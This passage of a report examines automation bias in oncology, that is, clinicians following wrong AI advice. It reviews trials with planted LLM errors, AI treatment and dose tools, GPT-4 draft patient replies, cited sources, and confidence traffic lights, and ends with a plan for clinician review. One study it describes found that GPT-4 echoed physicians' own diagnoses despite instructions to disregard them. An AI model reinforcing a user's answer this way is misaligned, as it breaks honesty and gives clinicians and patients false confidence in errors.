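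The tasks differ as well. A pathologist whose first estimate is 60% can move halfway toward a wrong AI estimate of 20%, finish at 40%, and still be on the right side of the 25% cutoff. She relied on the AI considerably, but her answer doesn't count as overturned. For a radiologist choosing between neighboring BI-RADS categories, a small shift in judgment is enough to change the answer. The advice may also be harder to check in one task than in another.

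To estimate how many patients wrong advice will affect, a service needs to know how often clinicians give up a correct decision to follow it. The tool in the earlier example makes severe errors in 3% of 2,000 treatment decisions a year, or 60. If oncologists would have been right on their own in 48 of those cases but followed the AI in half of them, 24 patients a year would get a worse plan because of it. If they followed it in a tenth, about five would. The studies of pathologists, radiologists and general diagnosis don't show which rate is more realistic for oncologists choosing a cancer treatment.

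### From test cases to practice

In all of these tests, the clinicians' answers had no effect on a patient. The Lahore physicians diagnosed people who existed only in vignettes, or short written case descriptions. The experiments depend on this, because it would be unethical to plant a dangerous error in a real patient's treatment plan to see whether the oncologist noticed.

Test cases are good for showing cause and effect. When researchers assign advice at random and everyone sees the same cases, a clear difference between the groups must come from the advice. The Lahore trial is therefore strong evidence that wrong LLM advice leads to worse diagnoses than correct LLM advice, at least on cases like these.

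These experiments are much less useful for predicting how often clinicians will miss wrong advice at work. *Do as AI say*, which gave physicians the same wrong advice labeled as coming from either an AI or a human, used only eight cases on a website. Its investigators acknowledge that an online test can't fully capture the risk of a real decision, and that they couldn't recreate the conversations in which doctors question each other about a patient. The sample also leaned toward less experienced physicians, who may depend more on advice.

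These studies could overstate or understate automation bias. Clinicians may take less care when no patient will suffer, which would exaggerate the bias. Rosbach and colleagues raise this possibility about their pathologists, who had no clinical background information and no other views of the slide. But people who know they are in a study may concentrate harder than usual. The Lahore physicians had about 12 uninterrupted minutes for each case, more than many doctors have to check an AI answer during a clinic.

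A clinician's wrong answer in a test would not necessarily lead to harm in practice. In a cancer service, a colleague at the tumor board might question the plan, or a pharmacist might stop the prescription. These safeguards could catch some of the errors that a single clinician accepts, unless the colleague and the pharmacist are reading the same AI summary.

A service could measure how wrong AI advice affects its own clinicians by recording their plans before they see the advice and having independent specialists establish the right answer afterwards. It would need many cases, because with a 3% error rate, 500 recommendations would contain only about 15 wrong ones. If clinicians followed seven of those, the true share of wrong recommendations they follow could be anywhere from about 25% to 70%.

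## How AI advice changes cancer treatment decisions

Researchers can count how often clinicians follow wrong advice only if they know the right answer. In diagnosis, a biopsy or a later scan usually provides it. In treatment, several choices may be defensible, the outcome may take years to appear, and the best choice depends partly on what the patient wants.

### Over-reliance without a single right answer

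Suppose a 78-year-old man with lymphoma can have an intensive treatment or a milder one that is less likely to give a long remission. His oncologist leans toward the milder treatment but changes her mind after an AI recommends the intensive one. If the cancer returns three years later, she won't learn whether it would have returned sooner on the milder treatment. And if he cares most about staying out of the hospital, the intensive treatment may be wrong for him even if the AI estimated his survival perfectly.

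*Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* (Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem in radiotherapy. A patient's record shows what happened after the dose given, but not what would have happened after a different dose.

Over-reliance on treatment advice therefore needs a different definition from the ones used in tests with planted errors. One workable definition is giving the advice more weight than the evidence behind it justifies, regardless of how the advice turns out. Researchers can test for this by changing the evidence for a tool and observing whether clinicians change how much they depend on it. However, someone has to judge how much weight the evidence justifies, and experts may disagree.

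Predictions are easier to judge because they can eventually be compared with the outcome. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) reports an example from its first author's team, which builds prediction tools for head and neck cancer. In 2025, the team noticed clinicians trusting a "digital twin", a computer model of an individual patient, without reservation in cases where the team knew some of its predictions were wrong.

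 The paper gives no count of these cases, so they show that such trust occurs but not how common it is.

### When a model contradicts a clinical trial

*Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, Lam and colleagues, 2024) tested how physicians weigh an AI model against a clinical trial. In early 2023, the researchers asked 32 physicians to choose between two unnamed treatments, labeled red and blue, in 12 invented scenarios. The patient was always a 62-year-old man with newly diagnosed multiple myeloma. The scenarios differed in how well he could look after himself, whether he had kidney or lung disease, and whether his cancer had high-risk genetic changes.

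The physicians first saw the results of a simulated randomized trial. Patients who took the red treatment lived longer without their cancer growing than those who took the blue one, and had similar side effects. Next, the physicians saw an AI model's predictions for the individual patient. Finally, they read how well the model had performed on outside data and whether its training data included similar patients. After each step, they chose a treatment and rated their confidence from 1 to 10.

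In scenario A, the model agreed with the trial, and all 32 physicians chose red both before and after seeing its predictions. In six other scenarios, the model predicted no survival benefit from red. In five of these, most physicians then chose blue:

| Scenario | Patient eligible for the trial | Similar patients in the model's training data | Chose blue after the trial results | After the model's predictions | After information on the model's quality |
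|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Yes | Yes | 0 | 21 | 22 |
| D | Yes | Yes | 0 | 28 | 29 |
| G | No | Yes | 7 | 25 | 27 |
| H | No | Yes | 6 | 29 | 31 |
| K | No | No | 7 | 30 | 29 |

In scenario C, 66% of the physicians switched from the red treatment to the blue one. In scenario D, where the model also predicted worse side effects with red, 88% switched. In scenario L, the model predicted worse side effects with blue, and the number of physicians choosing blue fell from 11 to 5.

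In scenario K, the patient was too frail to qualify for the trial, and 72% of the physicians switched to blue after seeing the model's predictions. They then learned that the model's training data included nobody like him. Their average rating of the model's reliability fell from 5.59 to 4.75 out of 10, but only three changed their treatment choice, two to red and one to blue.

The physicians mostly did not discount the model in scenario K after learning that its training data included no similar patients. This information had more effect in scenario J, where the model predicted worse side effects with blue. Seven physicians moved from blue to red after seeing that prediction, and six returned to blue or chose it for the first time after learning about the training data.

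Three scenarios included another check of whether the model could reproduce the trial's results in a matched group of patients from observational data. In scenario E, average confidence rose from 7.16 to 7.56 when the physicians read that the model had passed, and fell to 5.81 when they read that it had failed. At the end of the study, 20 of the 32 physicians could not correctly describe this check.

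That question covered only the replication test, so it doesn't show that they misunderstood the simpler performance figures. Doctors also use many laboratory tests without knowing the chemistry behind them, but they need to know which patients a result applies to. The man in scenario E was too frail for the trial, so the model's success in reproducing it was only indirect evidence about him.

### Whether the switches were automation bias

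Hussain and colleagues interpret the switches as consistent with automation bias, partly because most physicians switched before reading about the model's quality in that scenario. However, the scenarios came in random order, so only about one physician in 12 would have seen any given scenario first. The others had already read about the model's performance in an earlier scenario.

The example in the paper's appendix describes a model with an excellent concordance index of 0.91, which means it could correctly rank two patients by how soon their cancer would progress about 91% of the time. If the physicians saw figures like this throughout, they had some reason to trust the model in scenarios C and D, where its training data included similar patients.

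Switching can also be sensible because a trial reports an average effect. A patient with high-risk genetic changes may benefit less than the average participant, and a good model could detect this. The case for switching depends on the model's survival curves. The paper describes the prediction in scenario C as "no benefit with red". If the curves for red and blue were level, the trial was still a reason to choose red. But the paper also calls blue the treatment the model supported, which suggests that the curves favored blue.

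The physicians switched without enthusiasm. In scenario C, their average confidence fell from 7.22 to 6.28 when they saw the model's predictions. They also had to choose red or blue, whereas in a clinic they could have looked for more evidence or asked a colleague.

The study has no comparison that separates trust in AI from trust in personalized information. The screen labeled the trial results "Population Level" and the model's predictions "Patient Level", which may have made the predictions seem more relevant. If another group had seen the same curves presented as a subgroup analysis of the trial, the difference between the groups would have shown how much the AI label mattered.

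The study also provides limited evidence about specialists. Sixteen participants were internal medicine residents, who don't normally choose myeloma treatments, 13 were hematology-oncology fellows, and only three were attending specialists. All the participants were under 40, and only 11% of the invited physicians took part. Because the treatments had no names, even the specialists couldn't use what they knew about real drugs.

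Scenario K is the best evidence of over-reliance because the physicians learned of a specific reason to doubt the model, its lack of data on similar patients, but mostly kept the treatment it recommended. Returning to the red treatment was not clearly right, though, since the trial didn't cover the patient either. The six follow-up interviews provide clearer examples of over-reliance. One physician dismissed the lack of similar patients as "not a big deal since it had good performance". Another saw the disclosure of this gap as honest and became more confident in the model because of it.

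### Errors that enter through the summary

The physicians in the myeloma study knew which information came from AI. AI can influence a decision less visibly when it summarizes the patient's record. Li and colleagues asked 16 oncologists to prepare tumor board cases with Copilot, Microsoft's general-purpose assistant, and with the Healthcare Agent Orchestrator, the software that clinicians tested at the Mayo Clinic. The oncologists were more willing to adopt the Orchestrator than Copilot. They were often overconfident in AI summaries but skeptical of AI treatment recommendations.

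The researchers also studied features meant to help users judge how far to trust the systems, including links to sources and records of the software's steps. These features did not align the oncologists' trust with what the systems could do, and a link may even reassure a clinician who never opens it.

Several of the researchers had helped present the Orchestrator, and Microsoft makes both systems. This calls for caution about the preference for the Orchestrator, but it is unlikely to explain the unflattering result about trust. The study included only 16 oncologists, which is enough to identify a pattern but not to establish how common it is.

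Clinicians have rated AI summaries higher than AI recommendations, so it is reasonable to be more skeptical of the recommendations. But that skepticism offers little protection if a clinician bases her own plan on an incomplete summary. Suppose a woman's breast cancer has returned, and years ago another hospital gave her nearly the maximum lifetime dose of doxorubicin, a chemotherapy drug that can damage the heart. The AI summary omits this treatment. The AI recommends a different drug, but the oncologist, relying on the summary, rejects it and chooses doxorubicin.

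The oncologist would honestly say that she had made the decision herself, and the record would show that she had overruled the AI. Her reasoning could be sound for the patient described in the summary. A service that treated overrides as evidence of independent judgment would count this dangerous decision as a success.

A tumor board can repeat the error if its members all rely on the same summary. In a hypothetical example, each of five specialists has a 30% chance of noticing the doxorubicin omitted from the summary when reading the full record. The chance that all five miss it is about 17% (0.7⁵) if they each read the record independently, but 70% if only one reads it and the others use the summary.

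*Development, Evaluation, and Deployment of a Multi-Agent System for Thoracic Tumor Board* describes AI summaries that Stanford's thoracic tumor board already displays during its meetings, with monitoring after deployment. Radiologists and pathologists who look at the original scans and tissue can still catch some errors in the summaries, but they are less likely to notice when a summary leaves out a drug the patient received at another hospital.

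*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) similarly advises clinicians to treat agreement between AI agents discussing a case as limited support if the agreeing agent only restates the first interpretation without re-examining the source material. Agreement from a colleague who has read only the summary is also limited support.

### When physicians' decisions become more alike

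AI advice can also make different physicians' decisions more similar. Niraula and colleagues studied this with ARCliDS, software that recommends how to change a patient's radiation dose partway through treatment. Nine clinicians assessed eight patients with lung cancer, and eight clinicians assessed nine patients with liver cancer. Each clinician chose a dose without AI, then saw the software's recommendation and its predictions of tumor control and side effects, and chose again.

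The clinicians changed 57% of their lung cancer decisions and 47% of their liver cancer decisions, usually toward the AI's recommendation. Individual rates varied widely, from two clinicians who changed none of their lung cancer decisions to one who changed all of them.

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation. For absolute agreement between individual clinicians, it rose as follows:

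| Cancer | Without AI (95% confidence interval) | With AI (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Lung | 0.10 (0.00 to 0.43) | 0.20 (0.04 to 0.58) |
| Liver | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) | 0.20 (0.05 to 0.54) |

Agreement was still very low with AI, and the intervals were wide and overlapping, so the increase may have been due to chance. The ASCO Post's *AI May Boost Efficacy of Cancer Care* reported simply that physicians using the AI made more consistent choices.

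Even a clear increase in consistency would not show that decisions had improved. In an invented example, the best dose for a patient is 2.0 gray (the unit of radiation dose) per session. Five physicians choose 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4, so their average error is 0.24. If each physician then moves halfway toward the AI's recommendation, the range of doses halves, whatever the AI recommends. The average error falls to 0.12 if the AI recommends 2.0, but rises to 0.30 if it recommends 2.6.

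More uniform treatment decisions are useful when physicians differ because of habit or oversight. But if the AI pushes them all toward the same mistake, a second opinion is less likely to catch it. Uniformity can also hide good reasons for treating patients differently, such as one patient's willingness to risk side effects that another wants to avoid.

The liver cancer results show how an AI's training data can shift physicians' decisions in the same direction. Treatment had controlled the tumor in 95 of the 99 patients in that data, and the model predicted a high chance of control at almost any dose. Higher doses therefore appeared to offer little benefit, and clinicians lowered the dose in 74% of the decisions they changed. This may have spared patients side effects, but the model had few treatment failures to learn from.

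In lung cancer, 76% of the changes raised the dose. One of the two clinicians who changed no lung cancer decisions wrote that several major trials had found no benefit from higher doses. Keeping those decisions unchanged reduced agreement within the group, but the clinician's reason was based on evidence. The same clinician changed some liver cancer decisions, so the refusal was not a general rejection of AI.

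Niraula and colleagues concluded that AI assistance improved decisions overall, based on a score combining predicted tumor control and side effects. The average gain was only 0.001 for lung cancer and 0.006 for liver cancer on a scale from 0 to 1, and the median change for lung cancer was slightly negative. ARCliDS, the AI system that gave the advice, also made the predictions, so the score can't be used to tell whether that advice was right. The researchers found no evidence of over-reliance, but their ability to detect it was limited because they had no independent standard for the best dose.

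### Editing a draft reply

Written drafts can have a stronger effect because the clinician starts with a complete answer. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The effect of using a large language model*, using 100 simulated questions from cancer patients. Six attending radiation oncologists in Boston first wrote their own replies, then edited GPT-4 drafts until the drafts were acceptable to send. Each physician handled 26 messages in each stage.

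| | Written by hand | GPT-4 draft | Draft after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 34 words | 169 words | 160 words |
| Agreement between physicians on content (mean kappa) | 0.10 | n/a | 0.52 |

The researchers sorted the replies' content into ten categories, such as education and instructions to seek care. The mix of content in the edited replies did not differ measurably from that in the drafts (p = 0.81), but it differed clearly from that in the handwritten replies. The physicians had evidently kept much of GPT-4's content as well as its wording.

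The drafts contained more education, self-care advice and instructions on what to do if symptoms changed than the physicians' own replies. Some of this extra content was probably an improvement, because a busy physician who types 34 words leaves out advice that she would gladly include if someone else wrote it. But the drafts were less likely to tell patients to come in for an examination or to describe what the clinician would do next.

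For a cancer patient with a new symptom, that difference can be dangerous. In 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%), physicians judged that an unedited draft posed a risk of severe harm, and in one (0.6%) a risk of death. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged or failed to convey how urgent the problem was. These figures don't show how often a dangerous reply would have reached a patient, because the physicians still had to edit the drafts.

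Chen and colleagues suggest that automation bias and anchoring (the tendency to stay close to a starting point) influenced the replies. The physicians did not know the source of the messages. If this means they didn't know an AI had written the drafts, anchoring is the better explanation, and a draft by a nurse or a colleague might have had a similar effect. Either way, the patient would receive a reply that appears to give the oncologist's own assessment but partly reflects the draft.

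Clinicians seem to use AI drafts more critically in practice. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a primary care study of 10,679 replies to real patients. Physicians with access to AI drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying. In the examples given, they kept the pleasantries but made substantive edits. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots seldom used the drafts and nearly always needed to edit them.

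Better drafts may weaken that habit. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate replies to 51 radiation oncology messages without knowing which system wrote them. Drafts from the records company Epic averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.27 and 4.39 for two newer systems based on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The clinicians also expected the newer drafts to need less editing. Better systems might produce fewer dangerous drafts, but if clinicians edit less, the dangerous drafts that remain might be more likely to reach patients unchanged. Cao and colleagues didn't measure editing time or patient outcomes, so their study can't show which effect would be larger.

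## Ways to reduce over-reliance and how well they work

Clinicians who ignored all AI advice would never follow wrong advice, but they would also lose the benefit of correct advice. Evaluating a way to reduce over-reliance therefore requires two figures. Uptake is how often clinicians who were wrong on their own switch to correct advice. Resistance is how often clinicians who were right on their own keep their answer when the advice is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found uptake of 64.3% and resistance of 64.6% among 46 physicians who answered dermatology questions.

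A measure that improves either uptake of correct advice or resistance to wrong advice can worsen the other. In a hypothetical example, oncologists make 1,000 treatment decisions with an AI tool. In 100 of them, the AI is right and the oncologist alone would have been wrong, and in another 20, the AI is wrong and the oncologist alone would have been right. With 70% uptake and 50% resistance, the advice corrects 70 errors and causes ten. Suppose a warning raises resistance to 80% but lowers uptake to 60%. The advice then corrects 60 errors and causes four. The warning prevents six errors but leaves ten others uncorrected, so it is worthwhile only if the six would have done more harm than the ten.

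Few researchers report both figures. Most report an average score, which can rise even while resistance falls.

### Deciding before or after the AI

AI advice has less chance to influence clinicians' thinking if they commit to their own answer before reading it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* with 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. The physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases, the same cases used in the earlier trial in which access to GPT-4 barely changed physicians' scores.

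This time the researchers instructed GPT-4 to analyze each case, compare its analysis with the physician's, and comment on where they differed. Twenty-seven physicians saw the AI's analysis first. The other 43 wrote their own answers using conventional resources, then gave them to the AI along with the case, and could revise them after reading its response.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources only | 75% |
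| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The physician-first group's 75% comes from answers they gave before seeing the AI's, so some of their later gain may reflect a second look at the case. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts a doctor acts on, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

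That doesn't make it safer for the AI to go first. The researchers didn't deliberately add errors to the AI's answers, and physicians usually benefit from relying on an AI that scores 87% on its own. The AI-first group might do worse than the other group whenever the AI is wrong.

The trial's closest figures to uptake and resistance come from the physician-first group. After these physicians read the AI's analysis, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. The same count isn't possible for the AI-first group, because those physicians never recorded an unaided answer. Having clinicians decide first is therefore useful in practice, because it lets a service see which decisions the AI changed.

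Having physicians decide first also had an unexpected drawback. GPT-4 tended to repeat physicians' answers, although the researchers had told it to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of physician-first cases, compared with 3% of AI-first cases. A physician who sees her own mistake repeated as a second opinion will probably become more confident in it. A service can avoid this by giving the AI the case without the clinician's answer, and hiding the AI's answer until the clinician has written hers.

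Physicians who decided first took modestly longer, averaging 688 seconds per case compared with 631 for the AI-first group, though the difference could be due to chance. It grew to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six participants who hadn't followed the instructions.

### Requiring reasons before showing the advice

Cognitive forcing functions are prompts or delays meant to make a clinician think hard about her answer. For example, the software may withhold its advice until she has given a reasoned answer, or ask her why the advice might be wrong. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

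That paper describes earlier research in which people relied less on wrong AI suggestions when they first had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong. Standard explanations of the AI's reasoning worked less well. But people often found the most effective prompts frustrating or cumbersome, and too much interruption can increase mental workload and reduce performance.

Results from a clinical task are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, cites a study in which 373 participants made psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. Three kinds of forcing function failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. These people may be the most likely to accept advice unchecked.

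Forced reasoning could also lower uptake of the AI's advice. An oncologist who has just written a paragraph in favor of one drug has a position to defend, and may read the advice mainly to find fault with it. Some clinicians in the sepsis study by Sivaraman and colleagues behaved this way without any prompt. A narrower question, such as "Which test result would change this plan?", would take less time and might lead her to check the important facts without having to argue for a treatment.

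### Explanations and confidence displays

If an AI system shows the reasons for its advice, clinicians should in principle be able to spot faulty ones. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, tested this with 28 clinicians who classified breast images as healthy, benign or malignant. They judged ten images at each of five stages:

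1. No AI
2. The AI's diagnosis alone
3. The diagnosis with a probability for each of the three categories
4. The same, plus the estimated location of any tumor
5. The same, with separate areas of high and low confidence for the location

Adding explanation did not always improve trust or diagnostic accuracy. All the clinicians went through the stages in the same order, so practice could have made the later displays look more helpful than they were, or tiredness could have made them look less so.

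The AI system was 81% accurate in testing, which would mean about two wrong suggestions in every ten images. An explanation that persuades clinicians to follow the AI more often could improve their answers on the eight images it got right and worsen them on the other two. Measuring only the clinicians' overall accuracy can miss these opposite effects.

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* and concluded that AI explanations can increase trust but may also lead clinicians to trust wrong recommendations. They argue that researchers should aim for "appropriate trust", in which clinicians rely on the AI only when its advice deserves it, rather than more trust overall.

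Explanations also don't reliably prevent the errors that bad AI advice causes. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, describes a randomized experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations of the AI's decisions did not eliminate the effect. Chanda and colleagues cite similar research in which heatmaps showing what had influenced the AI's output made radiologists quicker to accept both correct and incorrect diagnoses.

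Whether an explanation helps may depend on how easy it is to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. This fits Sánchez's suggestion that marked regions on a scan are easier to check than written conclusions. An oncologist can quickly compare "EGFR mutation found, report of March 3" with the laboratory report, but has no similarly quick way to check three paragraphs on why one drug combination suits the patient better than another.

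A confidence figure is even harder to check because clinicians can't tell from one case whether it is right. The same is true of a predicted risk of recurrence.

### Visible sources and searches

Links to sources seem to solve this problem because they give the clinician something specific to check. Chanda and colleagues built CORA, a tool that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages it uses. In their study, 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw CORA's answers and sources. They rated whether each source supported CORA's answer before deciding whether to change their own.

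Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But uptake and resistance depended heavily on whether the physician thought that at least one source supported CORA's answer:

| | Uptake of correct advice | Resistance to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one source seemed to support it | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| No source seemed to support it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

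The physicians had some reason to trust answers that seemed well supported. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions when most raters found at least one supporting source, compared with 65.8% when they didn't. But when a wrong answer seemed well supported, physicians whose own answer was right gave it up in 15 of 23 decisions. They did so even though they had committed to an answer first and had just rated every source.

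Chanda and colleagues suggest that a source can cover the right disease and drug without containing the evidence needed to support the answer. In cancer care, a trial of a drug in untreated patients might seem to support using it after two earlier treatments. The oncologist would have to notice that the trial didn't include patients like hers.

These results don't prove that the sources caused the switches, because the researchers didn't vary the sources at random. The wrong answers that seemed well supported may have been more convincing anyway, and physicians may have been less sure of their own answers on those questions. With only 23 decisions, the estimate of resistance is also imprecise (95% confidence interval about 17% to 53%). Still, the result agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that oncologists' trust did not match the systems' abilities, even with links to sources.

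Some newer systems, known as agentic AI, can search literature, use clinical calculators and analyze images while they work, and also display each step. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a physician could follow how the AI chose a drug for a patient with asthma and a dangerously fast heartbeat. The AI first considered adenosine, the standard drug. It then looked up the drug's safety in asthma, found a guideline that warned against it, and recommended verapamil instead.

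Yan and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3 with tools, o3 without tools, and GPT-4o. Three physicians assessed answers to 315 cases that included medical images. For each case, the physician ranked the three answers by how willing they would be to adopt them. The researchers counted a wrong answer ranked first as over-reliance, and a correct answer ranked second or third as aversion.

| | o3 with tools | o3 without tools |
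|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance (share of wrong answers ranked first) | 23.9% | 27.4% |
| Aversion (share of correct answers ranked second or third) | 4.6% | 52.9% |

The difference in over-reliance is small enough to be due to chance. The difference in aversion is very large, but the ranking method probably exaggerates it. If o3 was right both with and without tools, the physician could rank only one of the two answers first, and the other counted as aversion. If all three answers were wrong, the physician still had to rank one first, which counted as over-reliance even if the physician would have rejected them all.

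The table therefore shows which answers physicians preferred, but not how often they would follow or reject a single tool's advice. A better test would ask them to accept or reject each answer separately. It would also need to account for accuracy. Some of the physicians' preference was deserved, because o3 was right in 34.9% of cases with tools and about 22% without them.

A visible search also takes time to read. The physicians didn't find the agentic system's reasoning trustworthy in 50 cases. In 21 of these, the system had repeated searches or self-criticism without getting closer to an answer, which the physicians found slow to read. In another 15, it had found relevant evidence but applied it wrongly.

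### A traffic light from three language models

Software can warn clinicians which recommendations look doubtful instead of asking them to check every source. The Lahore researchers tested this in their second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted as a preprint in June 2026. Seventy-two physicians with training in LLMs worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

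The control group saw only the recommendations. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. Beside each recommendation, this group saw a numerical rating and a red, orange or green light.

The registry entry for *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* explains how the researchers planned to compute the rating. Three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) would each state how confident they were in the recommendation. The average of the three would then determine the color:

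- **Red:** below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests
- **Orange:** above that accuracy, but below 100%
- **Green:** 100%, which requires full confidence from all three models

Suppose ChatGPT's test accuracy is 85%. Ratings of 60%, 80% and 85% average 75%, so the light is red. Ratings of 70%, 100% and 100% average 90%, so the light is orange, even though one rating is much lower than the others. Showing the lowest rating as well as the average would reveal that disagreement. GPT-5.1 also supplied the advice it rates, so its rating is not an outside opinion.

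Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored the answers. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is a sizable gain compared with the 11.6-point gap between error-free and flawed advice in the first Lahore trial, but the true benefit could be less than two points. Because the treatment group saw both the accuracy figure and the lights, it is unclear which helped. This matters because the accuracy figure alone would be much simpler to provide.

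The preprint's abstract gives only one average for all six cases, so it doesn't show whether the warnings also made physicians doubt correct advice. An average gain of 7.6 points could mean that scores rose by 15.2 points on the three flawed cases and stayed the same on the others, or that they rose by 20 points on the flawed cases and fell by 4.8 on the others. The difference matters to a service because most of the advice it receives will be correct.

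The light could do the most harm by turning green for wrong advice. The researchers planned to compare results by color, but the abstract doesn't report this comparison, so it is unclear whether a false green light ever appeared or misled anyone. The trial could show little about this anyway, because all the physicians saw the same six recommendations. At most three lights could have been wrongly green, and three models would probably rarely have full confidence in an answer with a planted error. Participants in Chanda's study showed little resistance to wrong answers with seemingly good sources, which suggests that a false green light could be dangerous.

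A much larger share of red lights would be false in practice than in the trial, where half the recommendations were wrong. If a light turned red for 70% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones, then at the trial's error rate about seven in eight red lights would mark a real error. But if a cancer service received 2,000 recommendations a year and 60 were wrong, the light would turn red for 42 of the wrong ones and 194 of the correct ones, so fewer than one in five red lights would mark a real error. Clinicians might soon stop paying attention to them, and 18 wrong recommendations would get no red light.

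### When the checking models share an error

Averaging several models works best if they make different mistakes. If each of three models misses 20% of errors, and their misses are unrelated, all three will miss a given error 0.8% of the time (0.2³), compared with 20% if they always miss the same errors.

LLMs from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so they can have the same gaps. Three models trained before September 2026 could all lack information about a drug combination approved that month. They can also repeat the same error about a patient if they all rely on the same faulty summary, as members of a tumor board can.

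In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had a small LLM answer each question from a medical exam benchmark eight times to measure how often agreement is misleading. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions, and the shared answer was wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). On a set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. These figures come from one small model answering repeatedly, so they don't predict how often three larger models from different companies would be wrong together. But they show that agreement is a much weaker sign of a correct answer on hard questions, where a clinician most needs a reliable warning.

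Wang and colleagues also tried to separate correct unanimous answers from shared errors by having the model search for evidence against its unanimous answer and then answer again. Depending on the test, the model abandoned 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of correct ones, so most of the shared errors remained.

The researchers combined this test with a measure of whether the reasons given in the eight answers were compatible, and let the system answer only when the combined score was high enough. It then answered a little over half of the questions with unanimous answers, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong, compared with 13.4% of all unanimous answers. The system also withheld many correct answers, and in a clinic someone would have to work out those cases without it.

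Models that check a recommendation can't replace the patient's record or the current guideline. A traffic light would be more informative if at least one of its inputs came from outside the models, such as from a program that looks up the laboratory result or the drug's approval.

### Training

Neither Lahore trial measured how well teaching clinicians about AI errors reduces over-reliance, because both admitted only physicians who had already taken a course on LLMs. The second trial required that course to include at least ten hours of instruction.

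The 11.6-point gap in the first trial shows that trained physicians can still follow wrong advice, but it doesn't show how much the training helped. Without training, the gap might have been 23 points, which would mean training halved it, or the same 11.6 points, which would mean training made no difference. The second trial shows that warnings can help physicians who have already had training, so a service that trains its staff may still benefit from other measures.

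Training could also reduce uptake. A course built mostly on examples of AI mistakes may teach clinicians to distrust the tool in general, when they need to learn which kinds of advice to check. Practice with both correct and wrong advice might avoid this. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot course in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then used a chatbot in a diagnostic exercise.

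To measure the effect of training, researchers could randomly assign clinicians to take a course now or later. Before the second group starts, both groups would review the same cases, most with correct advice and some with wrong advice. The researchers would report uptake of the correct advice separately from resistance to the wrong advice. They could test the first group again six months later to see whether the effect lasts. A cancer service needs to know whether training works because a 20-hour course for 50 clinicians takes 1,000 hours of their time.

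## Running clinician oversight in a cancer service

Training and warnings help only if clinicians have the time and authority to act on them. A cancer service has to provide that time and authority. It also has to measure whether review works, because clinicians who see one patient at a time can't tell how many errors they miss.

### What the service has to decide

The service first has to decide which outputs a clinician must review before anyone acts on them. The panelists in Gallagher's report differed on this. Samyukta Mullangi of OpenEvidence suggested giving AI some autonomy in valuable, low-risk tasks, such as daily check-ins that clinics lack the staff to make. Puneeth Indurlal accepted autonomy for clerical work, where staff can correct a mistake later, but warned that an AI agent sorting patients' symptom reports might fail to escalate a serious one. Daily check-ins carry the same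 risk, since a patient on chemotherapy may report a fever during one.

Johnetta Blakely takes a stricter view in *Keeping Physicians in Charge of Oncology AI* (Gallagher and Blakely, 2026). She argues that anything high-stakes that reaches the patient must go through the physician, including the final click that places an order.

Each output also needs a reviewer. A service could divide the work like this:

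| Output | Reviewer | What to check every time |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment recommendation | The oncologist who signs the order, with a pharmacist for doses and interactions | Facts that determine the drug, missing results, current approval |
| Summary for the tumor board | One named member who reads the original record | Earlier treatments, biomarkers, dates |
| Draft reply to a patient | The clinician who sends it | How urgent the problem is |
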